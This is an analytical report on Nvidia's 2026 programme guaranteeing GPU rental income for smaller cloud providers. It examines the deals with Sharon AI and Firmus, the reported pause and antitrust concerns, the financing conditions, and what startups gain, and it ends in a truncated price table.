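The advantage doesn't last, because one-year rents fall over time while the fixed price stays the same. If Nvidia takes 18 per cent on average and the floor averages $2.36, the average rent must be about $4.29, of which the cloud keeps about $3.52. Over six years, a cloud with a reliable customer paying a fixed $4.00 would collect more than one that used the backstop, though it would wait longer for some of the money. Nishball and colleagues agree that a cloud with such a customer doesn't need Nvidia's guarantee. They add that renting the whole cluster to one customer for six years would go against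 the programme's purpose of supplying shorter contracts to a wider range of buyers.

A cloud also owns the GPUs when the guarantee ends. Nvidia described its share as applying to "the supported capacity", so the cloud can presumably keep all of the rent once the support ends. That rent could be worth having, since Nvidia says the A100, a GPU it introduced in 2020, is still in commercial use. An old GPU earns much less than a new one, but by then the cloud should have repaid the loan.

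All of these returns depend on one model's forecast of rents. Nishball and colleagues note that the cloud would earn more than 25.4 per cent if one-year rents fell more slowly than they assumed. It would earn less if rents fell faster, or if Nvidia took 50 per cent instead of the 40 per cent in their worked example. Most investors would still find a 25.4 per cent return attractive, but a cloud that signs with Nvidia accepts that its return could be anything from that down to roughly zero. In exchange, it gets a cluster it might not have been able to build and a record of running it, which may help it to borrow without Nvidia next time.

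### Earlier promises to rent capacity

CoreWeave, in which Nvidia already held shares, disclosed Nvidia's $6.3 billion promise in a regulatory filing on 15 September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). The deal, a new order under the companies' April 2023 master agreement, runs until 13 April 2032, according to Verdict.

Like the July backstop, the CoreWeave deal requires Nvidia to pay for capacity only if other customers don't want it. But neither report mentions Nvidia taking a share of CoreWeave's rent. Nvidia told Bloomberg that the agreement guaranteed computing capacity would be in place when needed. CoreWeave had other ways to borrow, so it was probably better able to refuse a revenue share than the smaller companies Nvidia approached in 2026.

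Also in September 2025, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to rent servers containing its own GPUs from Lambda, another neocloud, for $1.5 billion. This was closer to an ordinary rental than to a backstop, because Nvidia was a paying customer from the start, whether or not Lambda could find others. That is safer for a lender, since the income doesn't depend on demand from other customers, but more expensive for Nvidia, which has to pay for the capacity even when demand is strong.

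AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, used backstops before Nvidia made them into a programme. Nishball and colleagues first described AMD's offers in June 2025. AMD approached Amazon's and Oracle's cloud businesses as well as smaller companies such as DigitalOcean, Vultr, TensorWave and Crusoe. If they bought more AMD GPUs, AMD would rent back a large part of any capacity they couldn't sell, under long-term contracts, and use it to develop its own software.

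Only Nishball and colleagues describe AMD's offers, and they don't give prices or the size of the commitments, or mention a revenue share. Amazon and Oracle could raise money without AMD's help, so AMD's promise was probably meant mainly to reassure them that they wouldn't be left with GPUs that few customers wanted. Nvidia's GPUs were already in demand, so it was in a better position to charge for its guarantee.

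## What have the first clouds gained?

Nvidia has named two clouds that signed up on these terms, Sharon AI and Firmus. Neither planned to switch on its Nvidia-backed GPUs before 2027, so by early December 2026 neither had earned any rent from them. Both had a promise of future income, and Sharon AI had also raised a lot of money from investors. Sharon AI's progress is easier to follow because the company trades on Nasdaq and publishes quarterly accounts.

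### Sharon AI's $4.88 billion guarantee

In June 2026 Sharon AI announced a six-year agreement with Nvidia for up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs, which will fill 72 megawatts of new data-centre capacity in Australia. The company values the contract at $4.88 billion. On its August earnings call, it described this as the minimum revenue under the deal, an average of about $817 million a year (SharonAI, 2026).

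The average floor price follows from these figures:

40,000 GPUs × 6 years × 8,760 hours = 2.10 billion GPU-hours

$4.88 billion ÷ 2.10 billion GPU-hours = $2.32 per GPU-hour

The company also uses a rounder figure of $4.9 billion, which gives $2.33. Both results assume that Nvidia's promise covers every GPU for every hour of the six years. If the contract allowed for 5 per cent downtime, the average floor would be about $2.44. The first-year floor is probably well above the average.

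Nvidia has signed its promise, but customers are still only expected. Sharon AI's reporting blurs this difference. In August it reported 120 megawatts "contracted to end customers" and contracts worth $8.8 billion, with the Nvidia deal included in both totals. It had not yet announced any customers for the 40,000 GPUs. So Sharon AI still had to rent out 60 per cent of the capacity it counted as contracted, although that capacity had a guaranteed minimum price.

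IT Brief Australia reports that the company defines the $8.8 billion as the estimated amount customers have committed to spend over the full term of binding contracts. It is also not a forecast of revenue in the accounts. When a startup rents some of the Nvidia-backed GPUs, its payments will mostly replace Nvidia's commitment in that total rather than add to it.

### Sharon AI before the deal

Sharon AI had hardly any business when it signed the Nvidia deal. Its 2025 revenue was $1.57 million, and it ended the year with $71 million in cash, according to Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal, Canva customer reveal* (2026). The yearly minimum in the Nvidia deal is about 520 times that revenue. Sharon AI signed its first major customer contract, with the design-software company Canva and another cloud, GMI, in January 2026.

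Sharon AI had more success raising money than finding customers. It raised $125 million when it listed on Nasdaq in February, in an offering led by the investment firms Oaktree and Two Seas (Sharon AI, 2026). In the spring it sold $350 million of convertible notes, a form of debt that investors can exchange for shares. It also received $70 million for its half of a Texas data-centre venture. Converge Digest's *Australia’s Sharon AI Signs NVIDIA Deal for 40,000 GB300 GPUs* lists two more sources of finance, a debt facility of up to $500 million from USD.AI and a revenue-sharing facility of up to $200 million from Digital Alpha. The company may have drawn much less than these limits.

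In the same month as the Nvidia deal, Sharon AI raised $1.6 billion from institutional funds, almost three times what it had raised in the previous six months. This is the largest gain either cloud can show so far. The timing suggests that the guarantee helped, and investors probably would not have put in that much on the strength of quarterly revenue of $1.9 million. But the $950 million contract that Sharon AI signed with a technology company in May also gave them a reason to invest.

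### Progress since June

The guarantee is supposed to unlock loans, but there is little evidence that it does. In August James Manning, Sharon AI's chief executive, said that lenders could "bank the guaranteed revenues in their models". The lenders had finished their technical checks and the company was close to agreeing several debt facilities, but it had none to announce.

Sina Finance (2026) reported on 1 October that Sharon AI had obtained a $356 million loan secured on GPUs, at a fixed rate of 9.95 per cent. The report linked the loan to the company's overall plan for more than 68,000 GPUs by mid-2027, but did not distinguish the Nvidia-backed GPUs from the rest.

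The loan is too small to pay for the Nvidia cluster. At the $49,000 per GPU used in the earlier worked example, 40,000 GPUs would support almost $2 billion of borrowing, and $356 million would cover only about 7,300. The interest rate isn't encouraging either. CoreWeave paid slightly less in April on unsecured notes, and Burch and Margulies put the usual cost of debt for a new neocloud at 11 per cent or more. If the October loan is for Sharon AI's other clusters, it provides no evidence about the guarantee. If it is for the Nvidia cluster, the rate is at the very top of the range that Nishball and colleagues expected.

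Sharon AI could probably cover the shareholders' part of the cluster with the money it raised in June. If $2 billion is 70 to 80 per cent of the hardware's cost, that part would be roughly $500 million to $850 million. But the company also has to fund several other clusters, and by the end of September it already had $1.39 billion tied up in unfinished ones.

Manning expected to install the 40,000 GPUs in Melbourne during the first half of 2027 and to have customers paying for all of them by the third quarter. That schedule looks feasible for the chips, since MarketBeat reported that Sharon AI was seeing waits of 12 to 14 weeks for GB300s, though networking equipment took longer. Manning also said the startups he was talking to about the cluster wanted "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, but none had publicly signed, and he had a commercial interest in describing demand as strong.

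The ordinary clusters are further along, but their contracts take a long time to produce rent. In August Manning expected large clusters to start up around the end of September, with substantial revenue in the fourth quarter. *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026), a profile in the newsletter Second Order, reports that the company had revenue of $9.9 million and lost $43.8 million in the three months to September. Each customer tests its cluster before it starts paying, and two large clusters were not due to pass until December and January. If they do, Sharon AI expects annualized revenue of $400 million to $450 million in January, up from $50 million in September.

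Sean identifies customer sign-off as the step that was holding up the business. Power did not cause the wait, because all 12 sites with contracted customers had it. At least one customer has signed off. Sharon AI announced that the technology company behind the $950 million contract had accepted its first cluster, which released cash from escrow.

By November, Sharon AI had 129 megawatts under contract, including 72 for Nvidia. It expected 30 megawatts to be earning money from January 2027, a little over half of the 57 outside the Nvidia deal. The same delays could affect the Nvidia cluster, which is larger than anything the company has built, and a guarantee of demand is little help until a cluster has passed its tests.

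Shareholders liked the deal at first. The shares rose 25 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to AI Catalog, citing Yahoo Finance. They had risen almost as much on the day of a $1.25 billion contract with ESDS, an ordinary customer. In August they gained almost 16 per cent in a day as traders looked again at the Nvidia agreement, according to Webull's *SharonAI Shares Rally as Nvidia Deal Overshadows a Messy Earnings Quarter*. The company had just reported a quarterly loss of $430.4 million. Because it had so few customers, a loss that large was probably mostly a matter of accounting, as most of its 2025 loss had been.

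### Did Sharon AI need the guarantee?

Sharon AI signed large contracts without Nvidia's help both before and after June. By May 2026 it had signed $2.2 billion worth. In July it added a five-year, $1.32 billion contract with an AI lab for GPUs in New Zealand, and in August a $373 million contract with an AI platform. By November, its contracts with customers other than Nvidia totaled about $4.7 billion, nearly as much as the guarantee.

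These customers also pay much more than the floor price. Sharon AI announced that the August contract covers 2,048 B300s, which works out at about $4.16 per GPU-hour over five years. The ESDS contract, for about 8,200 B300s, comes to roughly $3.48. Both figures include some storage and other services, and the B300 is a slightly different product from the GB300. Still, $4.16 is close to the $4.00 that Nishball and colleagues estimate for a GB300 at a price fixed for six years, and the Nvidia floor is a little over half that.

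If Sharon AI rented out all 40,000 GPUs at $4.16 per GPU-hour and Nvidia took 40 per cent of the excess over the floor, Nvidia would collect about 74 cents per GPU-hour, or $258 million a year. Sharon AI would keep $3.42, slightly less than ESDS pays. On these numbers, Sharon AI would earn much more by finding the customers first and keeping all the rent.

However, the contracts signed after June are weaker evidence than they look, because some of that business may have come to Sharon AI through Nvidia. Manning told investors that the Nvidia programme "really put us on the map" with customers Sharon AI had not known before. Startups asking for part of the guaranteed cluster also asked what else the company would have in 2027 and 2028.

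The earlier contracts are a better test, and they show that Sharon AI could grow without a guarantee, but much more slowly. In June it expected to have more than 55,000 GPUs by mid-2027. Without Nvidia's 40,000, it would have expected about 15,000. Finding five-year customers for another 40,000 one contract at a time would have taken many months, and the company would have had to keep its data-centre space in the meantime.

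Ordinary customers provide money in advance, which the guarantee apparently doesn't. Manning described a typical contract in which the customer's prepayment lets Sharon AI order the hardware with less of its own cash. Capital Brief reported that ESDS had to provide $140 million in letters of credit or bank guarantees, about 11 per cent of the contract. By the autumn, customer deposits came to around $0.8 billion. But Sean notes that this money typically stays in escrow until the customer accepts the cluster, so it does more to reassure lenders than to pay for GPUs.

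Sharon AI therefore didn't need Nvidia to get started. It used the guarantee to make an investment almost three times the size of everything else it had planned, while limiting its losses if customers didn't come.

### Firmus and its campus in Batam

Firmus made its deal public at the end of June, just before Nvidia announced the general offer. Firmus plans a 360-megawatt campus on the Indonesian island of Batam, with up to 170,000 Nvidia chips arriving through 2027 and 2028. The partnership runs until 2034. Firmus is developing the site with DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and intended to open it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Quartz (2026).

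Firmus also wrote that it "expects to receive" between $25 billion and $30 billion from committed offtake agreements in the first six years. It based this on "customer commitments" but didn't name any customers. The wording doesn't make clear how much of the money would come from startups and how much would come from Nvidia's guarantee, which Sharon AI counts as a contract like any other.

If all 170,000 chips ran for six full years, $25 billion to $30 billion would come to between $2.80 and $3.36 per chip-hour. But the chips will arrive in stages, and if they came evenly over the first two of those years, the average would be $3.36 to $4.03. Sharon AI's average floor is $2.32, so either Firmus has negotiated a much higher floor, perhaps because many of its chips will be newer models, or its total includes rent that it expects from customers above the floor. In the second case, part of the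 $30 billion in the headlines depends on the market.

Firmus already had experience and money when Nvidia agreed to guarantee its income. It is a former Bitcoin miner, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*, so it had experience running power-hungry computers. In April it raised $505 million at a valuation of $5.5 billion, Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) reported. Coatue, a large investment firm, led the round, and Nvidia took part, which made Nvidia a shareholder before it agreed to the guarantee. If the campus succeeded, Nvidia would earn money from chip sales, a share of the rent and the value of its stake.

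### How many clouds have joined?

Only Sharon AI and Firmus are publicly confirmed, though the wording of NVIDIA's July post left room for others.

A possible third is ZanKore. In a list of AI hardware financings from 5 December, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) included a $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore among the deals that had not closed. The loan was waiting for a contract in which Nvidia would cover unsold capacity, and the two sides had not finished the terms. That sounds like the July backstop, but it isn't clear whether Nvidia would also take a share of the revenue. The case suggests that lenders want a finished contract before they release the money.

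Other Nvidia backstops don't belong on the list. CoreWeave's came earlier and has no reported revenue share. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* argues that it made CoreWeave's growth easier to finance and much harder for rivals to match, which is nearly the opposite of helping small clouds. In October, The Information reported a backstop for Nscale's Anthropic project. It would support a data centre for one very large customer, so it is probably also a separate arrangement.

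The confirmed participants are small by some measures but not others. Sharon AI's sales were tiny, and both it and Firmus are far smaller than CoreWeave. But Sharon AI had a stock-market listing and well-known investors before it signed, and Firmus was worth billions. ZanKore, which may join, has been in negotiations for a $3.1 billion loan. Every publicly known participant had serious backers before Nvidia stepped in.

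The guarantee alone would not be enough for such a company, because its shareholders would still have to pay their share of the hardware's cost. In the earlier example, that share is about $12 million to $21 million for 1,000 GB300s. At Sharon AI's planned power use, 1,000 GPUs would fit on one of the two-megawatt sites that Burch and Margulies consider the best opening for newcomers. The known Nvidia deals are 40 and 170 times that size.

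## What conditions does Nvidia attach, and why were some deals reportedly paused?

According to press reports, the only source for this, Nvidia wanted a say in who rents the GPUs it guarantees, and some of the clouds it approached objected. In November, Nvidia itself announced that its guarantee takes effect only when a cloud has its financing and a working cluster.

### The August pause

On 27 August 2026, eight weeks after the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some deals under the July offer. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Nvidia had stepped back the week before and might revamp the programme or fold it into another one, according to a Reuters story by Deborah Sophia.

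In the early weeks, Nvidia annoyed some potential partners by asking for so much control. It told some clouds that they could rent the chips only to approved customers. It also signalled that it preferred the capacity to go to several smaller AI firms rather than one large customer. Some Nvidia employees warned current and potential customers that the programme could draw antitrust scrutiny.

Nvidia replied that the model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware treated this as a denial in *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The Next Web wrote that Nvidia had not confirmed the pause, which is more accurate because Nvidia's statement doesn't mention individual deals, and some could be on hold while the programme remains in place.

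Tom's Hardware also asked why Nvidia would pause after committing $36 billion, but that figure covers agreements signed by 26 July, several weeks before the reported pause. Kress's remarks to investors on 26 August are harder to reconcile with a pause because, according to Gerut, she described the guarantee as a current offer, a week after Nvidia had supposedly stepped back. The two accounts are compatible if Nvidia paused only some deals, as the Journal reported.

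Nvidia has confirmed that the programme exists and is changing. The reports of a pause, customer limits and employees' worries all come from the Journal's unnamed sources, and Nvidia did not address any of these reports in its reply.

Nobody has named the paused deals. By 28 August, neither Sharon AI nor Firmus had said whether its deal was among them, The Next Web reported. Sharon AI still counted its 72 Nvidia-backed megawatts as under contract in November, so that deal seems to have survived. In October, Nvidia was in talks to give Firmus more backing after Firmus tried and failed to float its shares, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’*.

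### Doubts about the return

In November the Journal reported another reason for the pause, which Dina (2026) summarises in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*. About a month after the July announcement, Huang and Kress began to question the return on some of the deals. Huang asked his staff to find a way to judge whether the guarantees to smaller companies were worth giving. He had also told his finance team that the big cloud providers planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory on order than it needed.

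By October, Huang seemed to think Nvidia had plenty of buyers for its chips, and so less reason to help others buy them. He reportedly told neocloud chief executives at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin, "I don't even need you guys," and said he could give all the capacity to Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is already one of Nvidia's largest customers. The Journal's sources for the remark were two executives who heard it and one whom others had told about it.

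If Nvidia could sell the same GPUs to SpaceX without a guarantee, it would gain only the revenue share by offering one. In the illustration by Nishball and colleagues, a 40 per cent share averages about 77 cents per GPU-hour over six years, or roughly $40 million on 1,000 GPUs. Nvidia's promised floor payments on those GPUs total about $124 million. Nvidia would owe that much only if the cloud found no customers at all, but it is hard to see why it would take the risk for GPUs it could sell anyway.

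Poor returns and antitrust worries could both have contributed to the pause. Both explanations come from the same newspaper, so the November story only weakly confirms the August one.

### Who may rent the GPUs?

Nishball and colleagues wrote in July that a cloud with the backstop could rent to anyone. Nvidia's quarterly report supports this claim, as it describes agreements that let the cloud sell capacity to other customers without Nvidia's consent. Those terms are hard to reconcile with a list of approved customers.

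The most likely explanation is that the quarterly report covers contracts signed by 26 July, while the Journal's sources described negotiations. Nvidia may have asked for a right of approval that the first clouds refused, or added it to later drafts. Nvidia could also influence a cloud without that right, because the cloud will want more GPUs from it.

Nvidia has a reasonable case for some limits. Without them, a cloud could use the guarantee to get a loan and then rent every GPU to Microsoft or Meta. Their own credit would have supported the loan, so the guarantee would have done nothing for startups.

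Spreading the GPUs among several customers also reduces Nvidia's risk. Suppose one customer has rented all 1,000 GB300s in the earlier example and leaves at the start of the first year. If the cloud can't replace it, Nvidia owes the $3.68 floor on every GPU, or about $32 million for the year. If ten customers have 100 GPUs each and one leaves, Nvidia owes about $3.2 million. The protection is weaker in practice, because many startups would run short of money at the same time if investors lost interest in AI.

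The clouds had good reason to object. A right of approval lets Nvidia, the supplier of their most important equipment, decide which sales they can make, and several small customers take more work to find and support than one large one.

The cost of a refusal to the cloud depends on whether it has another customer waiting. Suppose a startup offers $5.00 per GPU-hour and Nvidia turns it down. After Nvidia's 40 per cent share, the cloud would have kept $4.47. If it has no other customer, it gets $3.68 from Nvidia and loses 79 cents. Nvidia gives up 53 cents and has to pay the $3.68, although it can use the GPU. This should discourage Nvidia from turning customers away when demand is weak.

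When GPUs are scarce, as they were for most of 2026, Nvidia loses almost no money by refusing a customer, because another will take the capacity at a similar price. A right of approval would therefore give Nvidia the most influence over startups when they had the fewest alternatives.

### The antitrust concern

Dominating a market is legal in the United States. The concern is that Nvidia could use its financial strength to control what its customers buy or whom they serve. For example, it might guarantee a cloud's income only if the cloud promised not to buy AMD's GPUs (exclusive dealing), or require clouds that want its GPUs to buy its networking equipment too (tying). Either practice could shut out rivals that have good products but less money.

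No report says that the July offer includes an exclusivity term. Nvidia does have one in a separate deal, in which it is guaranteeing leases for OpenAI at a data-centre campus in Ohio. The campus will "exclusively host NVIDIA infrastructure" under 20-year leases, subject to limited exceptions, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. If Nvidia asked the smaller clouds for the same exclusivity, the antitrust concern would be much more serious.

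The customer limits raise a different problem because Nvidia also invests in AI companies. Dina writes that it took part in 129 venture deals over the past year, compared with 49 in 2023. With a right of approval, Nvidia could steer scarce GPUs to startups it partly owns and away from their competitors. It could also keep the GPUs from hyperscalers that are developing rival chips. Nobody has reported that it has done either.

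American courts judge most limits of this kind case by case. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania*, a 1977 case about where a television maker's dealers could sell, the Supreme Court ruled that courts should consider such a restriction's overall effect on competition. Nvidia could argue that its limits get GPUs to more companies, including new ones that compete with the hyperscalers. A court would probably be more sceptical of that argument from Nvidia than from a small supplier, because clouds that dislike Nvidia's terms have few alternative suppliers.

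Huang's remarks in Berlin could add to the concern. He reportedly told the executives there, "You're not charging what you should be charging." Their companies compete with one another, and under the July offer Nvidia earns more when rents are higher. But suppliers often advise customers on pricing, and nothing in the Journal's account suggests that the clouds agreed to raise prices together.

The Next Web reported that, as of 28 August, no regulator had opened an inquiry into the programme and none seemed imminent. It attributed the pause to people inside Nvidia rather than to outside pressure. The legal risk is hard to judge because the contracts are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the customer limits are binding or whether a cloud may use rival chips alongside the guaranteed ones.

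### The conditions Nvidia announced in November

On 17 November, Nvidia said that its commitments start only once the cloud has secured financing and the capacity is running and accepted. It also said its support would be "disciplined and selective".

Kress told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). She said that the conditions clarified existing terms and that Nvidia's policy had not changed.

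She is probably right about acceptance. Nvidia's 2025 promise to CoreWeave had a similar condition. In August, Nvidia wrote that its Ohio guarantees would take effect in phases as conditions were met, including data centres becoming ready for service. Its payment schedule for the AI cloud agreements is also consistent with her view, because nothing falls due until 2027, when Sharon AI plans to install its guaranteed GPUs.

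It is less clear whether the financing condition is old. When Nvidia described the AI cloud agreements in August, it mentioned "certain criteria" for its share of the revenue but no requirement that the cloud secure a loan. That description was a short summary, so the contracts could still have included such a requirement. Technopolis News reports that the Ohio guarantee also depends on financing and that Nvidia had not made this public before. Companies that had already signed may have known about the condition months before it was reported.

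Nvidia has more clearly changed how it chooses partners. In July it publicly invited cloud companies to join, and by November it was emphasising how carefully it would choose them. The pullback began before Huang left. According to the Journal, he started it himself, and Technopolis News cites reports that Kress, as finance chief, cut the guarantee for OpenAI's campus from $250 billion to $105 billion. A cloud company applying in December could therefore find terms similar to July's but have a smaller chance of being offered a contract.

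### Can a cloud still borrow against the promise?

The July offer was meant for clouds that couldn't get a loan on their own. If Nvidia's promise starts only after a cloud has a loan, and lenders won't lend without the promise, the cloud still can't borrow the money it needs to grow.

If "secured financing" means a signed loan agreement, the cloud, the lender and Nvidia can avoid a deadlock by signing their contracts on the same day, with each contract taking effect only if the others do. Lenders to large construction projects do this routinely. The loan agreement then meets Nvidia's financing condition, and the lender has Nvidia's signature before it releases any money.

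Technopolis News writes that the customer must have secured "its own financing", which could mean that clouds must find a lender that doesn't need the guarantee. That condition would be much harsher, but a cloud that could meet it would have little use for the offer.

Two unfinished deals also support the milder reading. ZanKore's lenders were apparently waiting for a final contract with Nvidia rather than for Nvidia's commitment to take effect. In October, Nvidia was considering credit support for Nscale's Anthropic project. Nscale had disclosed a month earlier that it had no binding financing commitments for the infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (2026). Nvidia was evidently willing to negotiate with a cloud that didn't yet have a loan. Both deals' terms may differ from the July programme's, though.

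Acceptance is a bigger problem for lenders. The cloud has to pay for the GPUs, install them and get them working before Nvidia owes anything, so the lender could lose money if the cluster is late or never passes its tests. Lenders took a similar risk on CoreWeave's deal with Meta, but CoreWeave had far more experience of building clusters than Sharon AI.

Even a short delay could leave a cloud unable to make a full loan payment. In the earlier example of 1,000 GPUs rented entirely to Nvidia, the cloud had about $5.6 million left after its first-year loan payments. Starting the cluster three months late would cost it about $6.1 million of floor income after running costs, so it would miss part of a payment unless the lender had allowed for a late start or the cloud had cash in reserve. Lenders can reduce this risk by postponing the first repayment or asking shareholders to put in more money,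 but both make the deal more expensive for the cloud.

The cloud also needs funding until the cluster passes its tests. Sharon AI can draw on the money it raised in June. In the July quarter, Nvidia gave longer to pay only to certain customers with investment-grade ratings. Smaller clouds might be able to borrow from the financing platforms Nvidia is planning with Apollo, BlackRock and four other firms, which are meant to raise more than $500 billion over time. These platforms still depended on final agreements when Nvidia described them in August.

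Huang's answer in Berlin was to get customers to pay upfront, which would move the financing problem back to the startups.

Borrowing in the meantime had also become more expensive. CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15 per cent in October, Parekh reports, compared with about 10 per cent for its five-year unsecured bonds in July. A loan secured on GPUs and a signed Nvidia contract should cost less than that. But if a lender based the rate on the cloud's own credit until the cluster was accepted, six months' interest on a $49 million loan would be about $3.7 million at 15 per cent, rather than $2 million at 8 per cent. Clouds with wealthy shareholders could absorb that cost or avoid borrowing until the cluster was ready, but a newcomer with little money of its own might never reach the acceptance test.

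## Do startups get more GPU time, or cheaper GPU time?

By early December 2026, the publicly known deals had given startups neither more GPU time nor cheaper GPU time. Sharon AI and Firmus did not plan to switch on any Nvidia-backed GPUs before 2027, and renting a GPU cost more than it had a year earlier. Startups don't sign these deals themselves, so they benefit only if the clouds that do sign install GPUs that would otherwise have gone elsewhere and rent them out on terms startups can meet.

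### GPU time due in 2027

Sharon AI's 40,000 GPUs in Melbourne, due in the first half of 2027, would supply about 350 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously. Firmus plans up to 170,000 GPUs in Batam, but they will arrive in stages through 2028, so only some can be running by mid-2027. More GPUs may follow, because Nishball and colleagues wrote in July that many other neoclouds had backstops they had not yet announced.

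The first renters won't get GPUs quickly, although Nvidia told startups that the model could mean faster access, without a wait for a site, power and construction. A startup that contacted Sharon AI in July 2026 about the guaranteed Melbourne cluster faced a wait of roughly six months to a year. On Sharon AI's August earnings call, Manning described an ordinary contract in which the hardware arrives within three to four months of the customer's prepayment and the rental starts in month five. That wait is shorter on paper, but it assumes that the data-centre space is ready and the cluster passes its tests promptly. Startups that come later could get access sooner if Sharon AI still has GPUs to rent when the Melbourne site opens.

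The cluster may also serve fewer startups than its size suggests. Manning said potential customers were asking whether he could promise them another 5,000 or 10,000 GPUs later if they took 5,000 of the 40,000. Eight customers of that size would fill the cluster. At $4.16 per GPU-hour, the price in Sharon AI's August contract for similar chips, 5,000 GPUs would cost about $182 million a year, or $547 million over three years, which few startups can afford. Sharon AI could split the cluster further, and Nvidia reportedly prefers several smaller customers to one large one, but even 500 GPUs would cost about $55 million over three years.

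It is also unclear how much of this GPU time is extra. Manning called access to Nvidia's chips one of the most critical constraints in the market, because manufacturing limits and demand from hyperscalers restricted the supply for everyone else. If Nvidia was selling every chip it could make, the 40,000 GPUs for Melbourne would otherwise have gone to other buyers, some of whom would also have rented them to startups. Startups would then gain access to fewer than 40,000 additional GPUs, but they would still benefit from any that a hyperscaler would have used for its own products. If Nvidia had more parts on order than it needed, as the Wall Street Journal later reported, more of the 40,000 would be extra.

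### Renting from Melbourne or Batam

The two known sites, Melbourne and Batam, are far from most American and European startups. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between San Francisco and Melbourne takes at least 125 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables don't follow the shortest path. Batam is just across the water from Singapore, but it is no closer to California than Melbourne is.

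Training tolerates distance well. The GPUs in a cluster exchange enormous amounts of data within the building, but the startup only has to send in its training data and retrieve the finished model. Sending one petabyte over a 10-gigabit connection still takes more than nine days. Manning sees the trouble of moving petabytes between clouds as a reason for customers to stay. It also gives a startup with its data in Virginia a reason to hesitate before moving to Melbourne.

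For inference, how much the delay matters depends on the product. A company that summarises a million documents overnight won't notice an extra eighth of a second per request, and a chatbot user who already waits a second for an answer probably won't either. The delay matters more for live voice and code completion. It also matters more for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, if each step has to cross the Pacific. An agent running on a server in San Francisco that makes 50 calls, one after another, to a model in Melbourne would lose at least six seconds to distance. The startup could avoid most of that delay by running the agent's other software in Melbourne too.

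Sharon AI's location attracts customers in Australia and New Zealand that have to keep sensitive data in the region. Under similar rules elsewhere, a European hospital could not keep its records in Melbourne. Manning says Sharon AI's customers are global, so some evidently accept the distance.

### Would a startup get a one-year contract?

The floor price should cover the loan payments when a short-term customer leaves, assuming that Nvidia's promise then applies again.

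In the earlier example of 1,000 GB300s, the floor starts at $3.68 and falls 18 per cent to about $3.02 in the second year. If a startup rented all of them for one year and left, and the cloud needed two months to find another customer, Nvidia would pay the cloud about $4.4 million for those two months. Running costs would take $1.3 million and loan payments $2.4 million, leaving the cloud with about $0.7 million. Without the floor, the cloud would have to cover the whole $3.7 million itself.

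This is how the offer is supposed to produce short rentals, and Nishball and colleagues list contracts of less than a year among Nvidia's aims. In July they wrote that Firmus would offer many contract lengths in Batam. Sharon AI's plans are better evidence because Manning has described them in detail, and they are disappointing. In August Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, asked him whether the Nvidia-backed GPUs would be rented on one- or two-year contracts. Manning replied that demand was "in the three to five-year range" and that he wanted a mix of contracts within it. He added that every customer would love the longest term it could get.

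This seems to conflict with Nishball and colleagues' claim that inference providers would rather go without GPUs than sign for more than a year. Both claims could be true of different companies, since AI labs accept longer contracts and a startup that refuses them would soon drop out of talks with Sharon AI. Customers also ask for longer contracts when they expect a shortage. And Manning was speaking to investors, so he had good reason to present long contracts as what his customers wanted.

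Sharon AI has its own reasons to prefer longer rentals. The floor protects its lenders much better than its shareholders, so shareholders would profit from one-year rentals only if the company kept finding new customers at good prices for six years. A company that had barely started renting out large clusters might sensibly accept less money for more certainty.

Nvidia's guarantee may still have shortened the contracts a little. Nearly all of Sharon AI's other large contracts run for five years, so a three-year contract in Melbourne would be an improvement, but it would be no shorter than the minimum CoreWeave reportedly set in spring 2026.

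The guarantee could help more with credit. A cloud might turn away a startup that is willing to sign for three years, because no lender would rely on the startup's promise to pay. With Nvidia backing the loan, the cloud can accept that startup. The guarantee will therefore probably most help startups that have money but weak credit and can plan three years ahead. It does much less for startups that can't plan that far ahead.

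Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI may gain little for that reason, since all three are inference providers. The Next Web presented them as examples of customers the offer is meant to serve, but Nvidia's post doesn't quote anyone from the three startups or say that any of them has signed with Sharon AI or Firmus.

### What GPU time cost in 2026

The price of renting an H100 for a year rose from about $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026, according to an Nvidia post about GPUs as an investment. For a startup renting 1,000 H100s, that adds $5.7 million a year. The median on-demand price, which customers pay by the hour without a commitment, rose from roughly $2.00 to $2.70 between October and June. Nvidia cited these prices to persuade investors that its chips hold their value, so it had a reason to choose a period when rents were rising. But SemiAnalysis also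 reported a 40 per cent increase when it launched its own index of one-year H100 rents in the spring. It attributed the increase to demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to demand for GPUs from AI companies that had just raised money.

Prices over a longer period give Nvidia's case less support. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index from the data company Silicon Data in which the H100 fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. It also reports a fall of 64 per cent from a peak of $8 in late 2024, but most customers can't have paid $8, since the index was at $3.06 shortly before. The higher figure probably reflects the list prices of expensive providers.

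EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported two figures from the same week in October 2026. An index of actual neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The advertised price was 29 per cent higher, perhaps because larger customers negotiate discounts. A small startup that has to accept the listed price could be paying more than Nvidia's figures or the transaction index suggest.

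| Date | H100 price measure | Price per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 | Crosley |
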